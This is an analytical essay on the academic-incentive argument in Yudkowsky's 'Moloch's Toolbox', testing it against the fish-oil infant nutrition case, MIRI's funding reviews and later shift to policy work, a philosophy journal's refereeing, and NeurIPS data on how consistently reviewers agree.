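# Academic incentives in "Moloch's Toolbox" and the case for independent research institutes

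## What "Moloch's Toolbox" says about journals, hiring and grants

"Moloch's Toolbox" is the third chapter of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about when a person can expect to know or do better than the institutions around them. Yudkowsky, a decision theorist, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a donor-funded nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI became known for its research outside universities on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Yudkowsky thinks that academic science rewards the wrong things and that nobody inside it can change this alone. In the book's next chapter, he uses this criticism to defend MIRI.

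Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the name "Moloch" from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and gave it to coordination failure, in which people's separate choices keep producing an outcome that everyone dislikes. He thought that blaming a demon helps people notice that there is no one to blame. The "toolbox" is a set of ideas, mostly from economics, about how such failures arise and why they last.

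### Inadequate systems and inexploitable ones

A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice. Yudkowsky calls a Nash equilibrium inferior if everyone in it would be better off in another one that they could reach by moving together. It frustrates him when people fail to make that move, because the better arrangement would be stable once they reached it. He isn't surprised when people fail to reach good outcomes that would be unstable because each person would gain by cheating.

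The book's second chapter adds two more terms. A system is inadequate when it leaves cheap, large benefits unrealised. If nobody has taken an available way to save 10,000 lives for $100,000, the health system is inadequate at that rate. A system is inexploitable when an outsider who sees a fault cannot gain by acting on it. Yudkowsky's example is a town with a housing bubble. Many people may see that the houses are overpriced, but they have no practical way to bet against a particular house. They can only decline to buy, while the optimists go on bidding.

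A system can easily be both badly run and hard to beat. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, the book's fourth chapter, Yudkowsky describes people who spotted a badly run field, entered it and failed. They assumed that doing better on the measure they cared about would be enough to win, but the insiders were already competing hard for something else. Individuals can sometimes still make small improvements for their own benefit. Yudkowsky found no study of using very bright light to treat his wife's winter depression, so he hung about 130 bright bulbs around their flat, and he reports that it mostly worked. He expected neither money nor fame from it.

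He applies the same terms to research funding in a deliberately crude model. Researchers in a field chase citations, while grant-makers care only about human health. Some researcher will take up any visible project that yields at least two citations per day of work. A project could do enormous good per dollar and still attract no researchers, because it yields too few citations. But a single researcher who cares more about health than about citations can close this gap, since the grant-makers will gladly fund the project.

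Yudkowsky then supposes that grant-makers want prestige, which he measures in "microHawkings". At 20 microHawkings per dollar, some funder will always pay $50,000 for an association with Stephen Hawking. An altruistic researcher can't find a funder for a cheap life-saving project that brings neither citations nor prestige, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher to do it. Yudkowsky concludes that one well-placed altruist can often get around one fault in a system, but that two faults are harder to overcome.

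This conclusion depends on the two altruists not finding each other. Yudkowsky partly acknowledges this when he notes that academia matches researchers to funders far less efficiently than a stock market matches buyers to sellers. If a donor and a researcher with the same unusual aim do meet, nothing in the model prevents the donor from funding the researcher. A donor-funded institute is roughly this arrangement, so the model allows a way out of the trap it describes.

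### Three causes of failure

"Moloch's Toolbox" sorts the causes of failure under three heads, and Yudkowsky cheerfully admits to forcing some things to fit.

Sometimes the people making a decision don't benefit from it. For example, a funder who pays for a large study to confirm an earlier result gets little credit for it, even if it helps many patients.

Sometimes decision-makers can't reliably learn what someone else knows. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the economists' "lemons problem". A used car in good order is worth $10,000, but the buyer can't tell it from a bad one and offers only $8,000. Owners of good cars withdraw, the average car on sale gets worse, and offers fall again. He thinks public attention works in much the same way, because someone who has found a real scandal sounds just like the many others shouting about theirs.

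Sometimes the whole system is in an inferior equilibrium, meaning that it has faults in several places at once and anyone who fixes just one ends up worse off and changes little. Yudkowsky emphasizes this explanation most, and his account of science is largely an application of it.

### How the dialogue explains science

Most of the chapter is a conversation between three invented characters. A Visitor from a better-run world keeps asking why Earth works as it does. Simplicio, a student, blames wicked and stupid people. Cecie, the "Conventional Cynical Economist", replies each time that people are responding sensibly to one another. They start with American hospitals that fed sick infants a formula Yudkowsky believes was poisoning them. The Visitor asks why nobody ran a study large enough to settle the matter.

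Cecie begins with how scientists get credit. In the Visitor's world, one scientist suggests an effect, and two others, who may not communicate until they have submitted their findings, check it and estimate its size. The funders of all three share the credit. On Earth, the discoverer gets nearly all of it. Editors of the most prestigious journals don't print replications, so ambitious researchers don't do them. They run small studies with just enough subjects to reach "statistical significance", the conventional threshold for announcing a positive result.

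The Visitor asks why researchers don't combine the small studies. In the Visitor's method, they would divide the probability of each study's data if the treatment worked by its probability if the treatment didn't, then multiply these ratios across independent studies. Three small studies that each favour the treatment by 3 to 1 would together favour it by 27 to 1, even if none would impress an editor alone. Cecie answers that researchers who used unconventional statistics couldn't publish in the best journals, and then wouldn't get hired. She overstates the obstacle to combining studies, since medical researchers routinely pool small trials by conventional methods, but her claim about hiring doesn't depend on that obstacle.

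The Visitor then asks why anyone pays attention to such journals. Cecie says that university hiring committees do, and explains why by comparing journals to Craigslist, a classified-ads site. Sellers use Craigslist because the buyers are there, and buyers use it because the sellers are there. Even a better site would open with no users.

Her main parable concerns a magical tower that only people with some intelligence and conscientiousness can enter, and that takes four years off the life of everyone who does. Employers have few other ways of spotting those qualities, so they start to prefer applicants who have been inside. Soon everyone wants to go in, and somebody puts up a fence and charges hundreds of thousands of dollars for entry. Then a competitor opens Tower Two, which takes the same four years but charges less. It struggles because the ablest people already go to Tower One, which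 leads employers to prefer applicants from there, and that preference keeps the ablest people applying. An employer who recruits from Tower Two instead gets weaker candidates, and an applicant who goes there gets lower offers.

The tower fairly obviously stands for a university degree. Yudkowsky calls the arrangement a signalling equilibrium. It lasts because each side uses the same costly mark of quality and expects the other to go on using it. Cecie warns that whoever builds an alternative to the towers will first attract the people who couldn't get into them, so the alternative will get a reputation for weirdness and incompetence whatever its merits. She compares this to Velcro shoes, which small children and the elderly adopted first and other adults have avoided ever since. Any research institute outside the universities, including MIRI, faces this problem.

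Journals fit the same pattern. Researchers send their most impressive papers to prestigious journals because committees look there, and committees look there because that is where the impressive papers are. A committee that gave equal weight to lesser journals would end up giving tenure, a permanent university post, to less prestigious people. Editors are constrained too. An editor who demanded replications along with each discovery would lose authors with exciting results to a rival. If she printed papers in an unfamiliar style, other researchers wouldn't cite them, and her journal would fall in the rankings.

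Cecie accuses Elsevier, the scientific publisher, and a few other firms of buying up the most prestigious journals and charging more and more for access while contributing almost nothing. Unpaid volunteers do even the editing and the peer review, which is the judging of papers by other researchers in the field. Economists call this kind of income rent, because the owner can collect it only when customers can't leave. Cecie concedes that a few editorial boards have resigned together and started new journals, but most of the prestigious journals have kept their prestige. She reasons that if scientists can't leave a publisher they resent together, they will find it even harder to agree on new statistics or new rules of credit, where the case for change is less obvious.

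"Moloch's Toolbox" discusses grants through an imagined scientist who writes proposals for the big, expensive, definitive study that everyone agrees somebody ought to do. The study would benefit infants, who have no say in her promotion. She doesn't get the money, and she loses her momentum toward tenure during the months she spends writing.

All this explains well why a bad arrangement would last, but it does much less to show that the arrangement is bad. If the prestigious journals were very good at picking out the best research, authors and committees would still behave just as Cecie describes, and a lone defector would suffer in the same way. So the stability of the journal hierarchy is little evidence about whether a better one is available, and anyone who thinks there is one has to argue for it separately.

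### An illustration with numbers

A simple game with made-up scores reproduces the lock-in. Authors and hiring committees, treated as two players, each choose between an old journal and a better new one. Each player scores 2 if both use the old journal, 3 if both use the new one, and 0 if they differ, since the author's papers then don't count and the committee has nothing to judge by.

| | Committees use the old journal | Committees use the new journal |
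|---|---|---|
| **Authors use the old journal** | 2 each | 0 each |
| **Authors use the new journal** | 0 each | 3 each |

Each party gets 2 if both use the old journal and 3 if both use the new one. In either case, a party that switches alone gets 0, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria, but the old-journal outcome is worse for both parties.

Suppose an author thinks there is a probability *p* that the committees will switch. On average, moving to the new journal is worth 3*p* to her, and staying is worth 2(1 − *p*). Moving is better when 3*p* > 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 40%. At 30%, she would expect 0.9 from moving and 1.4 from staying.

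Committees make the same calculation about authors. Everyone can privately agree that the new journal is better and still not switch, because each side puts the other's chance of switching at, say, 10%. Yudkowsky gives a similar example from venture capital in the second half of the chapter. An investor who thinks hair colour is irrelevant will still back only red-haired founders if she expects the next round of investors to insist on red hair.

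The threshold is lower for people whose careers depend less on committees. Suppose a tenured author gets 1.5 instead of 0 from using the new journal alone, and her other payoffs stay the same. She should move once the chance of a general switch passes about 14%. A researcher whose employer ignores journals altogether might not need to make this calculation.

A conditional pledge would solve the problem for everyone else. Each author and committee promises to use the new journal from a fixed date, provided that enough of the others sign. If enough do, they all move and get 3; otherwise nobody moves and everybody keeps their 2. As long as people keep their word, signing never leads to the 0, so an author no longer has to guess what the others will do. The Visitor's world has a standard system for such pledges, and he is puzzled that Earth has Kickstarter but uses it mainly to pay for video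 games. He adds that people must trust whoever organises the move and know that others do too. They would also have to agree on one new journal, and scientists who think the old system is bad may well disagree about its replacement.

### The evidence is mostly medical

The infants in the dialogue are real newborns who can't digest food and need parenteral nutrition, which goes straight into a vein. For decades American hospitals used a formula whose fat came from soybean oil, and many of the infants developed liver disease. Omegaven, a European product made from fish oil, seemed to reverse it. According to figures Yudkowsky takes from a popular diet book, of 42 infants who received fish oil after their livers were already damaged, 3 died and 1 needed a transplant. Of 49 who received soybean oil, 12 died and 6 needed transplants. In 2016 an American doctor still needed special permission to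 use Omegaven.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Omegaven on 27 July 2018, according to Texas Medical Center's *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies* (2018). The approval was only for children who already have the liver disease. The drug's 2023 label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, adds that nobody has shown that Omegaven prevents the disease or that its ratio of omega-6 to omega-3 fats explains the results.

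That ratio is central to Yudkowsky's account, in which the remedy is simply to match the fats in breast milk. The trials were also weaker than his tone suggests. In AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018), FDA staff judged them too small and too poorly designed to show that Omegaven was better than soybean oil, or even as good. Later results are more favorable. *Pathogenesis and Management of Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease* (2025), a medical review, describes a study in which the condition reversed in 75% of infants on fish oil and in 6% of those who stayed on soybean oil. Yudkowsky was probably right that the treatment works, but he was too sure about why.

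The case is less clear as evidence about academia. Scott Alexander's *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story* (2021) follows the account of Kathleen Gura, the Boston Children's Hospital pharmacist who did most to win the drug's approval. Her group wrote almost 20 unsuccessful grant proposals, and journals had little interest in its case reports, which seems to fit Cecie's description of academia. One rejection was even based on credentials. But Gura remembers repeatedly getting the reply "Everyone knows it's not the lipids." Reviewers thought she was wrong, and offering a discovery didn't help her, even though Cecie thinks discoveries are exactly what the system rewards.

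*Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story* explains why there was no large trial. After a small randomised trial, the Boston doctors refused to run a bigger one, because they would have had to leave some infants on soybean oil. The manufacturer saw no profit in seeking approval and didn't apply until 2012. Alexander blames the cost of the approval process. In *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story* (2021), a reply to the blogger Kevin Drum, he argues that FDA officials did their jobs well and that the drug still arrived five to ten years late. Nobody is a villain in this version either, but the trap is regulatory, and journals and tenure play only a small part in it.

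The chapter's other hard numbers also come from medicine, on hospital infections, deaths under anaesthesia, and heart patients who did better while senior cardiologists were away at conferences. Its discussion of universities consists of analogy and assertion. Yudkowsky gives no count of rejected replications and no data on how committees weigh publications. His notes cite work on college as a signal of ability, but that work concerns students. Many academics would recognise Cecie's description, which is some evidence for it but doesn't show how much good research the system loses.

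Some of the medical equilibria have also shifted. Yudkowsky used to cite infections from central lines, the tubes that hospitals place in large veins, which a five-item checklist could cut by half or more. When he looked again in 2015, hospitals had partly adopted such precautions and infections had fallen 43% nationwide. According to a note in the chapter, this was partly due to a law that made federal payments to hospitals depend on reducing infections. Anaesthetists may have adopted safer standards partly because their patients kept suing them, according to another note. In both cases an outside party changed insiders' incentives without anyone having to organise a pledge. A large research funder could try the same with journals by telling its grantees where to publish. In the numerical example, the committees do better to follow once the authors have moved.

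## MIRI's case for working outside universities, and how outsiders judged its research

In "Moloch's Toolbox", Yudkowsky leaves readers to work out whether a research institute could escape the trap he describes. He addresses this directly in the next chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, where he recalls a trip to meet Europeans who worked on threats to human survival. Several of them asked why he and his colleagues at MIRI thought they could do better than academia.

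He answered that MIRI was small and relied on individual donations, so it could ignore many of the demands that shape academic research. Its staff didn't have to "publish or perish", meaning keep producing papers or lose their posts. The disadvantage was that they would fall behind in the competition for space in the best journals. Yudkowsky thinks an organisation that wants risky long-term research has to accept this disadvantage.

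He meant only that MIRI's incentives looked better for one set of technical problems, but his listeners seemed to hear a boast that its researchers outranked professors. He didn't think his point was original, since academics complain about the same pressures all the time.

Yudkowsky also warns against finding inadequacy everywhere. A sloppy enough cynic could dismiss what physicists say about the Higgs boson because physicists work in universities. He rejects the cynical theory that the parents of the infants with liver disease didn't much care, since some of them drove for hours every month to fetch Omegaven from Boston. He also says that picking the right side in a dispute between experts takes far less work than contributing something original to a reasonably healthy field. MIRI had chosen the harder task, so its case depended on other researchers neglecting alignment, and general complaints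 about academia weren't enough.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave a more modest reason in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He thought that MIRI's problems were often "an awkward fit for academia", and that some deep problems might be unsuited to the usual methods of computer science without being especially hard. He preferred to leave machine-learning researchers the problems they were likely to solve anyway. This argument is easier to defend than Yudkowsky's, because academia could be very good at what it does and still leave gaps between its fields.

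In an appendix to Soares's comments, Yudkowsky explains why he didn't expect reviewers to be impressed. He thinks a technique that really makes an AI system safer will probably have a simple core that fits in three paragraphs. A reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still flailing around. His example is a proposal by another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, for building an AI system that is indifferent to whether people switch it off. The proposal completely failed to work, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress because people who knew about it would see that there was an unsolved problem.

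If he is right, reviewers who reward difficulty will undervalue some of the most useful work. But many ideas look simple because there isn't much in them, so an institute that takes his view needs a test other than difficulty to tell useful simple ideas from trivial ones.

### What the argument needs

An institute like MIRI can do better research because of its incentives only if it escapes the pressures of academia and doesn't acquire others that are just as bad. Its staff must also be able to tell good work from bad without relying on journals and referees.

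MIRI largely avoided relying on journals, but its independence from funders is less clear. In 2015, donations other than grants made up about $1.4 million of its $1.6 million revenue, which fits Yudkowsky's description. Thousands of people have given money, but MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists twelve contributors who have each given at least $500,000. They include several cryptocurrency investors, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, the Thiel Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. Rich donors may not judge research by citations, but they have opinions about it, and an institute that depends on a few of them has a reason to keep them happy.

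### Open Philanthropy's assessment in 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to find out how good MIRI's research was. Its staff found this unusually hard because few people were clearly qualified to judge. The staff asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer researchers, because they wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute.

All five results came from agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical programme on how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. Four were about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too much computation to check. The fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about systems like itself.

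The four technical advisers who took part were Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who were at universities, and Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who were at the AI labs Google Brain and OpenAI. Two advisers read each of the four papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, so it presented that one in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

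The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, its advisers thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. This is awkward for MIRI, because experienced supervisors are one of the things a good university provides. However, the comparison covers only the five results, and MIRI had produced other work.

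The advisers also doubted that the research would make AI much safer. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning (training large neural networks on data). Deep learning has since driven most of the progress in AI. Soares had hoped that basic research could change which kind of powerful system came first, but so far it hasn't.

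Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. Its staff were unsure of their assessment. They credited MIRI with working on the dangers of advanced AI when few others did, and thought traditional funders were unlikely to support it.

Part of the grant was compensation for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review, which was several times what charities usually spend. MIRI's leaders didn't have to satisfy a tenure committee, but like the imagined scientist in "Moloch's Toolbox", they spent a lot of time trying to convince a funder.

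### What Soares predicted

Before the reviews came in, Soares wrote down how likely he thought each paper was to get good, middling or bad reviews from the outside academics.

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem-proving software that reasons about itself | 10% | 65% | 25% | Reviewer impressed |
| Optimal predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews |
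| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Reviewers unexcited |
| Online learning with unbounded delays | 8% | 57% | 35% | Little new, and gaps in a proof |

Soares gave the theorem-proving paper only a 10% chance of a good review, but it was the one that got a good review. Its only outside reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. But this wasn't a terrible forecast. If the four forecasts were independent, the chance that at least one paper would do well was 1 − (0.90 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.92), or about 50%.

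He was more clearly wrong about the paper on online learning. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone thought the result was incorrect. One reviewer found several problems in the main proof and couldn't verify it, but suspected the authors could repair it. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications. MIRI got this ordinary, useful refereeing because a funder had commissioned it.

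The theorem-proving paper was also the only one of the five results that had already been published in conference proceedings, which counts in favour of academic standards, at least as a test of technical skill. But one of the advisers who reviewed it thought the problem it addressed probably wouldn't matter for real AI systems. So the most impressive paper wasn't obviously the most useful, which is what Yudkowsky would have expected.

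Open Philanthropy acknowledged that MIRI had predicted, more broadly, that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, the lukewarm verdict is weak evidence of how important the work is.

Suppose reviewers would be lukewarm about 80% of important results of this kind and 90% of unimportant ones. Someone who initially gives the work a 20% chance of being important should lower that only to about 18% after a lukewarm review. This calculation uses likelihood ratios, which the Visitor recommends for combining medical studies.

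This doesn't help MIRI much, though. If qualified outsiders can't recognise its successes, donors have to take its word for them. Even Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before, remained unconvinced. Soares later took some of the blame, because a summary Dewey wrote partway through showed how badly Soares had explained several ideas.

Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic. This may be because the value of the work becomes clear only with time, or because people who find it promising are the ones who keep thinking about it.

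MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and said the criticisms were reasonable, even where it disagreed. It suggested that its explanations might be weak, or that the importance of its results might be hard to see from the papers alone.

### Logical induction and the 2017 grant

MIRI was more confident than the outside reviewers partly because of the fifth result, logical induction, which the reviewers hadn't seen. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and for improving those probabilities over time. The probabilities come to reflect both logical relations, such as two claims that can't both be true, and statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of pi.

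The papers on inductive coherence and online learning each dealt with one half of this. Soares agreed with reviewers that neither was compelling alone, and he had told Open Philanthropy in advance that he considered them a single result. The interesting discovery was that the simplest ways of achieving the two halves were incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. The academics had judged the two steps separately without seeing where they led, which is a weakness of assessing research one paper at a time.

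In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because one machine-learning researcher, whom others in the field regarded as outstanding, had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy hadn't previously found anyone of similar standing who was interested in AI safety and so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. Its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had made more grants in the area by then.

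This is a sensible way to fund long shots, and a committee that needed broad agreement might well have turned MIRI down. But it also meant that much depended on one reviewer and one funder. Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget, in the same year that Yudkowsky published his description of an institute that relied on individual donors.

A large funder can also influence other donors. MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraiser raised about $589,000 of its $750,000 target. While it was running, Soares worried that donors might be leaving MIRI's funding to Open Philanthropy, or taking its assessment as a reason to give less. He didn't know whether either was true, and later donations made up the shortfall.

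### A referee's report from philosophy

MIRI's researchers sometimes submitted their work to journals. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes refereeing a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal. Schwarz works on decision theory and says he enjoyed *Inadequate Equilibria*.

The paper proposes a new rule for making decisions, called functional decision theory. Schwarz thinks its advice about blackmail is insane. Suppose a blackmailer demands a dollar to keep a ruinous secret. Under most theories, the victim should compare what will happen if she pays with what will happen if she doesn't, so she should pay. Under functional decision theory, she should consider what would follow if the theory recommended paying. Blackmailers who are good at predicting their victims would mostly leave the theory's followers alone if it recommended refusing, so she should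 refuse, even though she is already being blackmailed and refusing will ruin her.

He says he didn't hold this against the paper, since he finds most published arguments unconvincing. He recommended that the editors let the authors resubmit it after major revisions. The editors rejected it because the authors had already revised it once and it still had serious problems.

Schwarz agreed that the paper made a significant point. But it didn't explain how to calculate probabilities if a mathematical function gave a different answer from its actual one. It also didn't mention similar theories by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and he thought it misdescribed the theories it criticised. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, was also mostly negative. A post on the forum LessWrong, *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, calls some of Schwarz's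 criticisms unfair or wrong.

Schwarz denies that the journal rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders or broke obscure academic conventions. He can't be certain of the editors' reasons, but his own complaints are specific, and a colleague who knew the literature could have raised some of them before submission. He also thinks the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revisions, in a field where leading journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. Yudkowsky had this sort of effort in mind when he said MIRI's researchers shouldn't compete for journal space.

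### What MIRI did next

From 2017 MIRI concentrated on a new programme of alignment research that involved more engineering. It also began to keep its research private by default, for fear of speeding up the development of dangerous AI. Outsiders therefore could not review much of its work. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI's spending peaked that year at $7.7 million, according to MIRI (2025).

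MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, both its own and the rest of the field's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It had begun to change its strategy in 2023, and in early 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. According to the newsletter *MIRI updates*, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results in time. The newsletter still credited the team with "some stellar work".

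Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Discussions leading to the decision, followed by grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He hadn't had to compete for tenure at MIRI, but he also didn't have the job security that tenure provides.

One commenter on the newsletter had drafted an open letter against the closure, but changed their mind after talking to the researchers. The commenter decided that the researchers would be better off with their own institution than with one whose leaders had lost hope in their work.

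By the end of 2025, MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and supported only a little alignment research. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year. MIRI aimed to raise $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years, and reports raising $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. Its work in 2026 has included policy memos and a channel for AI news.

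A MIRI employee who answered questions from potential donors online defended the agent foundations team as "a slam dunk at the time". The employee said many of the team's ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI, but didn't give examples.

None of this shows that an independent institute was the wrong place for the research. MIRI said it parted with the team because of a lack of time and didn't blame the quality of the work, although a farewell notice is an unlikely place to do so. Its leaders were equally pessimistic about alignment research in universities and companies. Nobody ran the same programme inside a university, where it might also have failed because the problems were too hard or deep learning advanced too quickly. Since MIRI kept so much of its research after 2017 private, outsiders can't easily tell whether the ideas or the organisation was at fault.

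## The case for academic quality control, and what studies of science show

In 2018 Dunja Šešelja, a philosopher of science, complained online about the $3.75 million that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI the year before. She was willing to assume that AI safety deserved money, but she objected that Open Philanthropy had justified a very large grant in a few lines, relying on one anonymous reviewer. For comparison, she mentioned the European Research Council's prestigious starting grants, worth about €1.5 million. When she asked how Open Philanthropy had assessed MIRI, it said it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's reasoning.

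Šešelja wanted a panel of experts to judge whether MIRI's methods suited its goals. She wanted applicants to show their competence, partly through their publications, and preferred an open call so that a funder could compare several groups. In the discussion that followed, she suggested paying in stages, with a progress check before each extension.

She thought a panel was necessary because any single reviewer may have a bias or a blind spot. She denied that panels must suppress strange ideas. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents drift, many scientists dismissed him too early. In her view, people who make this mistake confuse whether the evidence already supports a theory with whether the theory is promising enough to pursue. Experts can judge whether a theory is promising even if they don't yet believe it.

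Defenders of the grant replied that Open Philanthropy was deliberately looking for ideas that most people would doubt. They thought one person who understood a case deeply might choose better than a committee, and that alignment was too new to have obvious experts. An open call might also lead teams to relabel their existing work. One commenter pointed out that computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and guessed from a rough comparison with Norwegian computer scientists that MIRI's output per person was about normal.

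Open Philanthropy had consulted a panel in 2016, and the panel was unimpressed. So the disagreement is about what a funder should do when one outstanding expert is much more enthusiastic than the others. Šešelja's complaint about secrecy stands either way, and even one commenter who preferred Open Philanthropy's approach to hers agreed that nobody had answered it. Without the reviewer's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer saw something the panel missed.

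### Aaronson's defence of his own field

In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the book "a little gem" but thinks his own field is less broken than many others. Theoretical computer science has plenty of well-defined problems, and even a total outsider can get credit for solving one. Newcomers also don't need expensive equipment or permission from an ethics board.

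Aaronson doesn't think theoretical computer science is in perfect health. He asks why its members invented neither Bitcoin nor quantum computing, and whether they admire showy mathematics more than simple, revolutionary ideas. Some of them founded a conference, Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, to correct this. Aaronson likes the conference but says it came to look a lot like the rest of the field, which makes it a strong example for Yudkowsky's argument.

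Aaronson also doubts that bad equilibria explain most failures. He reckons that about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracy were caused by an "empty skull", meaning one person who could have fixed the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. A reader replied that the book is less about bureaucracies than about systems for finding things out. An obstinate official can explain why one office fails, but not why hiring committees at so many universities rely on the same journals. Still, it makes sense to check whether one person could fix a problem before concluding that everyone must act at once.

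A recent result fits his claim about outsiders. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published a conjecture about polynomials which, if true, means that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup PSI reports that its AI system proved the conjecture on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the result.

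In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) said he believed the proof before he understood it, because Lean had certified it and human experts had already gone through it. He didn't wait for a journal. The previous attempt at a proof was also checked outside the journals. Two mathematicians withdrew their preprint after a third found what looked like a fatal flaw, as Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

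Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but people still have to decide whether it is worth proving. They had decided long ago that this conjecture was, and Aaronson describes specialists and graduate students who built their whole research programmes around it. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then wrote an exposition of PSI's proof so that others could follow it.

Without that kind of work, a correct proof may be of little use to other people. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes the day in October when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Some came with Lean certificates, but almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving one of the conjectures, but she found the paper containing its proof impossible to read without AI help.

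Machine checking therefore weakens one argument for journals, at least in mathematics. A certificate could have settled the doubts about the gaps in MIRI's proof on online learning. But Open Philanthropy's advisers worried more about whether the theorem would make AI systems safer, which a certificate wouldn't have shown. After one journal had, in his view, discredited itself, Aaronson himself deducted ten points from "journals themselves as an institution" and awarded ten to posting work online for interested experts to filter.

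### How often reviewers agree

If people still have to judge importance, their reliability matters. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading conference in machine learning, where conferences play much of the role that journals play in other fields. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

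| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The random figure for 2021 comes from the acceptance rate of 22.7%. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of submissions. The real committees disagreed less often, but their disagreement rate was still closer to the random figure than to zero.

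The same data also show some agreement between the committees. When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it about 49% of the time, compared with only about 15% when the first rejected it. An acceptance is therefore some evidence about a paper, but weaker evidence about a young researcher who has submitted only a few. Someone with three papers that each have an even chance of acceptance has a one-in-eight chance of seeing all three rejected, if the decisions are independent. Cortes and Lawrence recommend putting less weight on papers at top conferences when judging individuals, which is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about hiring.

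Many of the disagreements were mild. When the organisers of the 2021 experiment asked the people in charge of the disputed papers to explain the disagreements, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. Counting near misses as agreement lowers the disagreement to 16.0%. The experiment also had a flaw, because some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who liked their paper more.

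Being more selective didn't make reviewers more consistent. The two committees in 2021 chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on only 3 of them. If the same is true of the most prestigious journals, hiring committees rely most heavily on the distinctions that reviewers make least consistently.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers seven years later. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, and a weak correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers the pair could trace. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are a crude measure, though, and Yudkowsky thinks researchers already chase them too much.

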